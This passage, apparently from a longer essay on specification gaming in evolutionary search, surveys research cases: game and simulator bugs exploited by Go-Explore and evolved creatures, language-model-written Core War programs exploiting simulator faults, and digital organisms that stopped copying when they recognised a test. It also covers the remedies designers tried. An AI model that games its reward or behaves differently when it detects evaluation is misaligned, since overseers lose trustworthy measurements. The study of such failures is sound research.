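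The warriors also became more general over the rounds, even with only one past champion as an opponent. Kumar and colleagues measured generality as the share of 317 human-designed warriors that an evolved warrior could beat or tie. Because ties count, a warrior could score highly just by being hard to kill, but one evolved warrior beat 80 per cent of the human-designed ones outright.

As the warriors became more general, those from separate runs performed more alike against the human warriors, though their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. It suggests that facing more opponents can push players towards the same general strategy, so evolving players against varied opponents may not make the winners diverse.

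Kumar and colleagues also tested diversity maintenance within each round. Their search used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. They grouped warriors by how much memory they covered and how many parallel processes they started. When they instead treated all warriors as one group, so that only the single best survived, fitness fell significantly, especially in later rounds. Variety therefore helped the search find warriors that beat past champions, but the researchers did not count exploits.

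### A trick that beats every opponent

Varied opponents reduce a trick's advantage only if some of them can resist it. If the trick works against all of them, competitive fitness sharing can't give honest players higher fitness than players that use it. Suppose player *a* beats every opponent that player *b* beats, and some others. The sum that gives *a*'s fitness then includes every term in *b*'s, plus terms for the additional wins, so *a* always has the higher fitness.

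For example, if 19 of 20 players use a bug that beats all ten opponents, and the other player beats six without it, that player scores 6/20, or 0.30. Each player using the bug scores the same 0.30 for those six opponents and another 4/19 for the remaining four, for a total of 0.51. The distant stone in five-in-a-row had this advantage against every program that stored the board in a vulnerable way.

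Coevolving opponents can sometimes evolve a defence, but only against a weakness in their own networks, because they can't repair the game's software. Suppose a bug in the robot duel let a robot gain energy by spinning. Spinners would beat ordinary robots from every species, and the champions entering the hall of fame would soon be spinners too. The two populations would then compete mainly on how well they could spin.

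Core War's simulator had faults of this kind. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues mention that the language model's programs exploited edge cases in it, such as numbers that grew exponentially to astronomical sizes. The researchers added code around the simulator to handle these cases. They don't state whether the programs that exploited them won battles. More opponents would not have fixed the faults, because every battle ran on the same simulator.

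## Archives of varied behaviour and the discovery of loopholes

The search that evolved Core War programs kept the best warrior of each of many kinds. Other searches that collect varied behaviour have produced results their designers thought impossible, such as a robot that walks without its feet touching the ground. One of these searches found a way to collect endless gems in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Software testers have begun to seek varied behaviour because it can lead a search to parts of a game that simpler tests miss.

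### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour, and the program divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of features, called the elite. The program starts with some random candidates and then repeats four steps:

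1. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of its elite.
2. It lets the copy play, and records its score and its features.
3. It finds the cell that matches those features.
4. It stores the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy beats the current elite. Otherwise it discards the copy.

Suppose the designers of Courier choose two features: whether the van crosses the river, and how many different houses get a parcel. The first van serves one house near the depot and scores 10. A mutated copy serves all three nearby houses and scores 30. Another copy serves one nearby house, crosses the bridge, drives around until time runs out and scores 10. Selection by score would probably discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it because no other van has crossed the river. Its descendants find the houses on the other side, and one of them eventually serves all eight and scores 160. Meanwhile,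 a van on the near side discovers the doorstep loop.

| | 0 or 1 house | 2 or 3 houses | 4 to 8 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the near side | 900 (doorstep loop) | 30 | empty |
| Crosses the river | 10 | 20 | 160 |

The looping van cannot replace the honest van in the grid, however high it scores, because they are in different cells. It doesn't get more offspring either, because the program picks all five vans equally often. If the vans were five NEAT species with these scores as their mean scores, the looping species would get 80 per cent of the offspring.

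But the trick can spread to other cells. A van that serves seven houses in 100 ticks and then makes 50 repeat deliveries at the last doorstep scores 570, so it replaces the van in the bottom right cell that made no repeat deliveries. The grid would keep both vans only if it had a feature that separated them, such as whether any house received more than one parcel. Designers who thought of that feature would probably have already fixed the scoring rule to exclude repeat deliveries.

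Candidates that behave differently can have similar genomes. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the elites probably lie close together in the space of possible genomes, because high-performing candidates have a lot in common. NEAT's compatibility distance might therefore put many elites in the same species.

The top right cell in the example should stay empty because the near side has only three houses. If a van filled it, the designers would know that something unexpected had happened.

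### Filling cells that should stay empty

Lehman and colleagues report two cases in which MAP-Elites found behaviour that the experimenters had ruled out. Both involved robots, not games.

In the first, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg within two minutes. To prepare it, they used MAP-Elites in a simulator to collect many different ways of walking. The score was speed, and the six features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground. If each fraction had five levels, the grid would have 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. One cell was for walking without any foot ever touching the ground.

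The team assumed that this cell would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's normal starting position did not count against it. A search for speed alone would have been unlikely to develop this gait. MAP-Elites would have kept even a very slow elbow walker because the cell was empty, and could then have improved it.

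Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. But the search found a movement that pulled the box towards the arm's base and then swept the gripper across the table, which forced its fingers open around the box. The arm could then hold the box and carry it to many positions.

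Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walking as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. They classify the gripper result as unintended debugging, because it defeated the purpose of disabling the hand. Both experiments required variety, so the search kept looking for results that the designers had ruled out.

Neither account compares MAP-Elites with a search that had a single goal, and such a search can sometimes find unexpected strategies too. The robot arm that whipped its elbow around to compensate for a disabled motor was evolved only to reach a target, although evolution took five times as long as it had before the motor failed.

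### Networks that test games

Testing a game automatically is difficult because the test has to play well enough to reach the later parts. Many games also involve randomness, so a recorded series of key presses that works once may fail the next time. *Neuroevolution-Based Generation of Tests and Oracles for Games* (Feldmeier and Fraser, 2022) addresses both problems with Neatest, which uses NEAT to evolve networks as tests. Neatest tests games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. Each network receives information such as the positions of figures on the screen and outputs actions such as key presses.

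Neatest doesn't use the game's score as fitness. It selects a statement in the game's code that no test has reliably reached, such as the one that announces a win, and rewards networks for getting close to it. A network that hasn't reached the statement gets a fitness of 1/f, where

f = 2A + b/(1 + b) + c/(1 + c)

A is the number of conditions the network still has to meet to satisfy the statement. b is how far the network is from meeting the next condition, such as the distance between two figures that have to touch. c is the number of instructions left if the program stopped partway through a sequence.

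When a network reaches the statement, Neatest tests it again under different random conditions. If the network succeeds ten times, it joins the collection of tests and the search moves on to another statement. This collection is like an archive with one cell per statement, except that each cell holds a reliable network, not necessarily the best one.

On 25 games, with 30 runs each, Neatest reliably reached 94.6 per cent of the code on average, compared with 89.1 per cent for random inputs. The difference in wins was larger, with an average of 20 wins in 30 runs for Neatest and 5 for random inputs.

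Feldmeier and Fraser (2024), in *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty*, added a search for novelty to Neatest and tested it on two games. In *CreateYourWorld*, the player has to get around a wall to reach a portal. Fitness depends on the straight-line distance to the portal, so it can mislead the search as it did in Lehman and Stanley's maze. In *PokéClicker*, the player buys upgrades in a series of menus. Some code runs only if the current menu has a particular name, and because a name either matches or doesn't, fitness can't measure progress towards a match.

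Novelty served only as a tiebreaker between networks with the same fitness. Neatest described behaviour by the state of the game when the network stopped playing, including the positions and sizes of the figures and the values of variables. The distance between two states was

d = 1 − (cos(s1, s2) + 1)/2

where cos(s1, s2) is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. This measure compares proportions and ignores overall size. If a state consisted only of a player's two coordinates, scaled from 0 to 1, the positions (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) would count as identical. Real games have more features, which makes such coincidences less likely.

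Each version ran ten times on each game for ten hours. In *CreateYourWorld*, novelty raised average coverage from 79.5 to 82.7 per cent, a statistically significant difference. All ten runs with novelty reached the next level, compared with seven of the ten without it. This second difference is weak evidence on its own, because a gap at least as large would occur about 21 per cent of the time if both versions were equally likely to reach the next level.

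In *PokéClicker*, adding novelty raised coverage from 45.8 to 48.0 per cent. The original version stopped making progress after about an hour, while the version with novelty improved sharply after five or six hours. Feldmeier and Fraser suggest that by then the archive held so many common behaviours that selection strongly favoured anything new. They chose both games because they expected novelty to help, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

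These results measure how much code the tests reached, not how many bugs they found. Courier's doorstep loop uses the same delivery instruction as a legitimate delivery, so tests could reach every statement without revealing the loop.

The 2022 study tested whether the networks could detect faults, but only faults that the researchers had introduced. Neatest recorded how a network's hidden neurons behaved in the original game, then raised an alarm if they behaved differently in an altered version. Averaged over the 25 games, it detected 65.6 per cent of the altered programs and raised false alarms in 19.7 per cent of tests on unaltered ones. Because this method treats the original game as correct, it can't identify a bug that was already in it.

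Feldmeier and Fraser hope to improve fault detection by evolving several tests for each part of a game, each reaching that part in a different way. This collection would be more like a MAP-Elites grid, and more likely to contain something like the doorstep loop.

### Endless gems in *Montezuma's Revenge*

An archive did lead to an exploit in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which none of Conti and colleagues' methods scored a point. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a method based on MAP-Elites whose archive stores game situations instead of networks. The group at Uber AI Labs again included Lehman and Stanley, as well as Clune.

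Go-Explore shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades of grey, and groups screens that then look the same into one cell. For each cell, it saves the state of the emulator, the score and the moves that led there. It repeatedly picks a cell, restores its saved state and explores from there with random moves. It adds any new cells it reaches, and replaces an old entry if it finds a path with a higher score, or a shorter path with the same score. A neural network learns to play only afterwards, by practising along the best paths. The exploration is therefore not neuroevolution, but it is a useful example of an archive combined with selection for high scores.

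In 57 of 100 runs, exploration completed the first level. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player normally collects gems for a short time before the game moves on. A particular sequence of actions triggers a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", which lets the player stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring path used this bug.

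Go-Explore's rule for replacing entries probably encouraged it. Suppose the archive contains a position in the treasure room with a score of 30,000. If the player collects another gem and returns to that position, the score is 31,000, so the program replaces the entry. It also resets its count of how often it has chosen that cell, which makes it more likely to choose the cell again. The search can therefore keep returning to the same room, because each gem raises the score and triggers another replacement and reset.

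Weaker searches rarely reached the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that, among earlier methods that reward players for exploring, one of the best completed the first level in only 10 per cent of its runs. Like the Courier population that stopped at 30 points, a search that never reaches the treasure room provides no evidence of what could happen there.

A second version of Go-Explore defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys, and preferred to explore from the highest level reached so far. It completed at least seven levels in all 50 runs, and none of the highest-scoring paths used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues credit the preference for higher levels, which directed the search away from old treasure rooms. Progress through the game then earned more points in the available time than the bug did. Both versions kept an archive, so whether the best paths used the bug depended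 on which parts of the archive the search explored from.

A later version, described in *First return, then explore* (2020), trained a network during exploration. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the network learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. This often backfired because another bug stops a player on its last life from advancing to the next level.

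### A second bug, found without an archive

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, used a method with no archive of behaviours and found a different bug in the same game. Groups of players explore by taking random actions, and the program regularly moves unsuccessful players to the highest scorer's position. If several players tie for the highest score, it chooses the one in the least familiar situation.

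The bug occurs in a room with a rolling skull. A player who jumps left from a rope while carrying a key and touches the skull's platform loses the key but gains points. Another key eventually appears in the first room, so the player can fetch it and repeat this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan had found no earlier record of the bug, and they had to write a detector to stop the search from exploiting it.

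Mhammedi and Cohan also tested a version that chose at random among the surviving players, ignoring how familiar their situations were. In eight runs, it never completed even the first level. This is good evidence that seeking unfamiliar situations takes a search further into the game. But they did not compare how often the two versions found the bug, so the experiment supports only part of the claim that variety uncovers more loopholes. A search that gets further has more chances to encounter a bug, and a preference for high scores then makes it repeat the bug.

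Some of their best final players also waited for the key in the first room to reappear, which let them complete levels faster. Mhammedi and Cohan accept this as a feature of the game because some levels require that key more than once.

### Choosing from an archive

An archive can preserve solutions that would be lost if only the champion were kept. In Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments, the highest-scoring path used the treasure room bug in 51 of the 57 successful runs, but the archive from each of those runs also contained a path that completed the first level without it. The researchers used 50 of these paths to train five networks, which averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert.

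They could separate the paths automatically because they knew about the bug. A player affected by the bug never leaves the treasure room, so they discarded every path that ended below the highest level reached in its run. Without that knowledge, someone would have had to watch the paths and notice the endless gems.

Watching everything in a large archive is rarely practical. Ten seconds of video for each of 15,625 cells would take about 43 hours to watch. An experimenter can start with cells that should be empty, such as the elbow walker's, or with scores that seem too high. In Courier, honest play can't earn more than 280 points, so the 900-point loop and the 570-point van would stand out. An exploit that scored only slightly more than honest play, in a cell the designers expected to be filled, could easily go unnoticed.

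The same problem arises when a language model writes the candidates, as in the Core War experiments. Neither feature of their MAP-Elites grid distinguished programs that exploited the simulator's faults from programs that fought normally, so both kinds could fall in the same cell. If the exploit scored higher, the grid would keep it and discard the normal program.

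## How exploits were removed

An archive can keep a player that uses the intended strategy alongside one that uses an exploit, but someone still has to recognise the exploit and rule it out. Experimenters have done this by changing the fitness function, repairing the simulator, making the game less predictable, adding objectives and judging the results by eye. They usually acted only after an exploit had appeared, and some of their corrections allowed new ones.

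### A penalty for shaking the cart

When the velocities are hidden, rapidly shaking the cart can keep both poles up, so NEAT's own benchmark used a changed score to rule out this exploit.

The remedy came from Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, and Stanley and Miikkulainen reused it for NEAT. A trial lasts up to 1,000 steps, and t is the number of steps the poles stay up. Fitness is

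F = 0.1·f1 + 0.9·f2

f1 = t/1000

f2 = 0.75 / Σ(|x| + |ẋ| + |θ| + |θ̇|), or 0 if t is below 100

where x is the cart's distance from the centre of the track, ẋ its velocity, θ the long pole's angle from vertical and θ̇ the rate at which that angle changes. The sum runs from step t − 100 to step t, which makes 101 terms.

The table gives the fitness of three invented controllers. Stanley and Miikkulainen don't state the units inside the sum, so the example uses metres, radians and seconds.

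| Controller | Steps survived | Average term in the sum | f1 | f2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.297 | 0.367 |
| Shaking | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| Calm, but drops the short pole | 150 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The steady and shaking controllers would tie if only survival counted. With the penalty, the steady one scores more than three times as much. The third controller fails after 150 steps but still beats the shaking one, because the sum ignores the short pole and survival has little weight. The search could therefore favor steady controllers that fail early for a while, but they can't become the final result, because a solution must also balance the poles for 100,000 steps.

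The penalty covers only the last 100 steps, which last two seconds. A controller could avoid it by shaking for most of the trial and then holding still, but keeping both poles nearly motionless for two seconds already requires most of the skill the designers wanted.

The penalty also makes the search slower. In a later comparison on this task, Enforced Subpopulations needed an average of 7,374 evaluations with the plain score and 26,342 with the penalty. Four other evolutionary methods also needed more evaluations with the penalty. This fits the idea that shaking is easier to evolve, although the averages don't show how many controllers shook.

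Once shaking scores less than steady balancing, a population that shakes is at worst stuck at a local optimum, and NEAT's species may help it escape. Under the plain score, they could not have helped in this way because no strategy scored higher than shaking.

In the same paper, Stanley and Miikkulainen call altering the fitness function ad hoc and warn that evolution may then behave differently from what the designer of the original function intended. They were discussing penalties for large networks, which NEAT doesn't need because it starts with small ones, but NEAT has no similar way to avoid shaking.

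### Repairing Sims's creatures one fault at a time

Karl Sims's virtual creatures had bodies made of blocks and small neural networks that drove their joints, and he evolved both together. When he rewarded speed on land, tall creatures fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, with friction and muscle forces switched off, so that a tall body had no stored energy left to use. He also used a settling period in a contest between two creatures for control of a cube, where falling onto the cube would have been an easy way to win.

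Other exploits came from faults in the simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues report that swimming creatures gained free energy by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's simple way of calculating motion accumulated errors at high speed. Jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

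Removing one exploit can take several changes. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out, and the vibration this caused moved them along. To stop this, the team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

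Fixing exploits doesn't always produce a sound simulator. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. According to Lehman and colleagues, the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### A corrected measure that failed too

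Peter Krčah evolved similar creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but also some towers that scored well without moving.

Krčah then measured how high each creature raised the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing. But some creatures evolved a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before, and Krčah discovered why only when he watched them.

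Sims had instead measured the height of whichever part is lowest at each moment. Suppose a somersaulting creature's foot is 70 centimetres up while its head is 2 centimetres from the ground. It scores 70 on Krčah's measure and 2 on Sims's. A creature that lifts its whole body 7 centimetres scores 7 on both. Sims's measure would therefore have ranked the real jumper first, but this advantage is hard to see without first thinking of the somersault.

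*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes an algorithm that evolves robots' bodies and neural networks, using speciation borrowed from NEAT. If Krčah also used this algorithm to evolve jumping, both tricks evolved in populations divided into species.

The same thing happened with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. In one project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

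### Random starts and sticky actions

Randomness can remove some exploits without anyone identifying them first. Machado and colleagues tested such a remedy against memorised Atari play in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). They tested it on the Brute, a program that records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements.

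One remedy, sticky actions, makes the emulator repeat the previous action instead of the player's latest choice 25 per cent of the time. If the player keeps choosing the new action, it takes effect at once in 75 per cent of cases, one step late in about 19 per cent and two steps late in about 5 per cent. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action therefore runs exactly on time in only 0.3 per cent of games.

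Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with learning methods that respond to the screen, including DQN.

| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

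With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62 and 96 per cent of its score, except in *Freeway*, where it hardly scored at all. DQN's scores changed by at most 11 per cent. Sticky actions may also lower the scores of players that use no exploits in games that depend on fast reactions. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues found that the learning methods did worse than in earlier studies only in *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*.

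Hausknecht and Stone found a similar pattern in players that, unlike the Brute, were evolved neural networks. They compared NEAT players that had evolved on predictable games with others that had evolved while one action in 200 was random. Randomly repeating actions hurt the first group as much as replacing them with random ones did, but had very little effect on the second.

They also tried random starts, in which the player does nothing for up to 499 steps. This changed the memorising players' scores in every game except *Pitfall*, where they scored zero either way. But it also considerably worsened the performance of the players that had evolved with randomness.

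Another weakness of random starts is that the game is just as predictable once play begins. Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still perform well, and that idle steps at the start have no effect in *Freeway*. They also warn that players can still trigger bugs with perfectly timed actions, as in *Q\*bert*.

### Exploits that survive randomness

Randomness removes exploits that depend on exact timing or a fixed order. For instance, the networks that ate after poison and abstained after food relied on the experimenters alternating the two. Lehman and colleagues report that presenting food and poison in random order easily solved the problem.

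Sticky actions may slow an exploit that tolerates small errors without removing it. Suppose they slow Courier's doorstep loop from two ticks per delivery to three. The van still makes 60 deliveries in 180 ticks and scores 600 points, more than twice the 280-point maximum for honest play. Honest play could outscore the loop only if each delivery took more than six ticks.

Simple strategies can be even more robust. Wilson and colleagues' crouching fighter in *Kung Fu Master* evolved although the emulator already repeated actions at random.

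For an exploit that works only some of the time, selection depends on the average. Let H be the score when the exploit works, L the score when it fails and A the score of honest play. The exploit has the higher average if its success rate is above

(A − L)/(H − L)

For the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert*, this threshold is below 2 per cent if the middle run counts as honest play, and the exploit worked in 8 of 30 games despite random starts. Sticky actions might work better than random starts. With them, a trick that needed 15 perfectly timed changes of action would work in only 1.3 per cent of games. But *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* measures their effect on memorised play and does not test this bug.

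A randomised test can also fail because the candidates themselves behave randomly. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster, so he measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than their parents. According to Lehman and colleagues, the organisms evolved to stop copying when they recognised the test's inputs.

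Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting organisms as soon as they outpaced their ancestors. Passing a separate test no longer helped, because he was now measuring copying in the normal environment.

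### More objectives and human judgement

The penalty for shaking combines two objectives, survival and calmness, with fixed weights. A method like those Mouret and Doncieux tested on robots would treat them separately. In the pole-balancing example, it would keep both the shaking controller, which lasts longer, and the calm one, which fails early. Once the steady controller appeared, it would replace both. The designer would not have to choose how to weigh survival against calmness.

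Scoring objectives separately doesn't remove an exploit that scores higher than intended play on one of them. If Courier rewarded both points and the number of houses served, the looping van would have 900 points and one house, and the van playing as intended would have 160 points and eight houses. Each van scores higher on one objective, so the method would keep both, and someone would have to choose between them.

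Using several objectives can still help a designer specify what they want. Peter Bentley evolved tables by rewarding a flat top, the ability to stand upright under a load and a low weight. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced several workable designs, and that one of the tables has been in use for nearly two decades. The approach was not enough in the game *NERO*, which had many sliders, and the team still had to close the wall-climbing loophole in the game itself.

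A penalty can sometimes work without describing the exploit. Qiu and colleagues (2025) penalised a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, so nobody had to predict which meaningless symbols would earn a high reward. But this requires a starting model that already behaves acceptably, and a game player that starts with random weights does not.

People can also reject behaviour that they never thought to forbid. Marc Schoenauer evolved models of underground rock layers to match the echoes from controlled explosions. The models scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept.

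In Picbreeder, a website for evolving images, people choose every parent by eye. Kenneth Stanley unexpectedly evolved a picture of a car there from one that looked like an alien's face. Because no formula defined success, there was no scoring loophole to exploit, and Stanley could change his mind about what he wanted.

Watching every candidate is rarely feasible in a game or simulation. Sims's runs had populations of about 300 and lasted up to 100 generations, so at ten seconds per trial, watching one run would take up to 83 hours. He instead inspected the most successful creatures from many runs and used some of them to start new ones. This is much quicker, but selection may have eliminated the alternatives by the time he looked.

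Human judges can also miss an exploit that looks like good play. A person watching a high-scoring *Elevator Action* player would have been unlikely to notice that it was receiving random noise instead of the bullets' positions.

### What designers need to know beforehand

The remedies differ in how much the designer has to know about an exploit before it appears.

| Remedy | What the designer has to know | What can still go wrong |
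|---|---|---|
| Changing the fitness function | A measurable difference between the exploit and good play | Another behaviour satisfies the new measure |
| Repairing the simulator | The fault that makes the exploit possible | The search finds another fault |
| Adding randomness | Which details of the game should not matter | The exploit tolerates the changes |
| Separating objectives | Another measurable sign of good play | The exploit remains among the candidates |
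| Human selection | How to recognise unacceptable play | The exploit looks acceptable, or nobody watches it |

Randomness and human selection require the least foresight, because the designer doesn't need to know the particular exploit in advance. A designer who adds sticky actions, for example, only has to decide that success should not depend on perfect timing.

Recent experimenters still fix exploits after finding them. Examples from 2026 include Mhammedi and Cohan's detector for the endless-key bug and Kumar and colleagues' additions to the Core War simulator. These fixes address behaviour the researchers had already seen, so a more extensive search may find other exploits.
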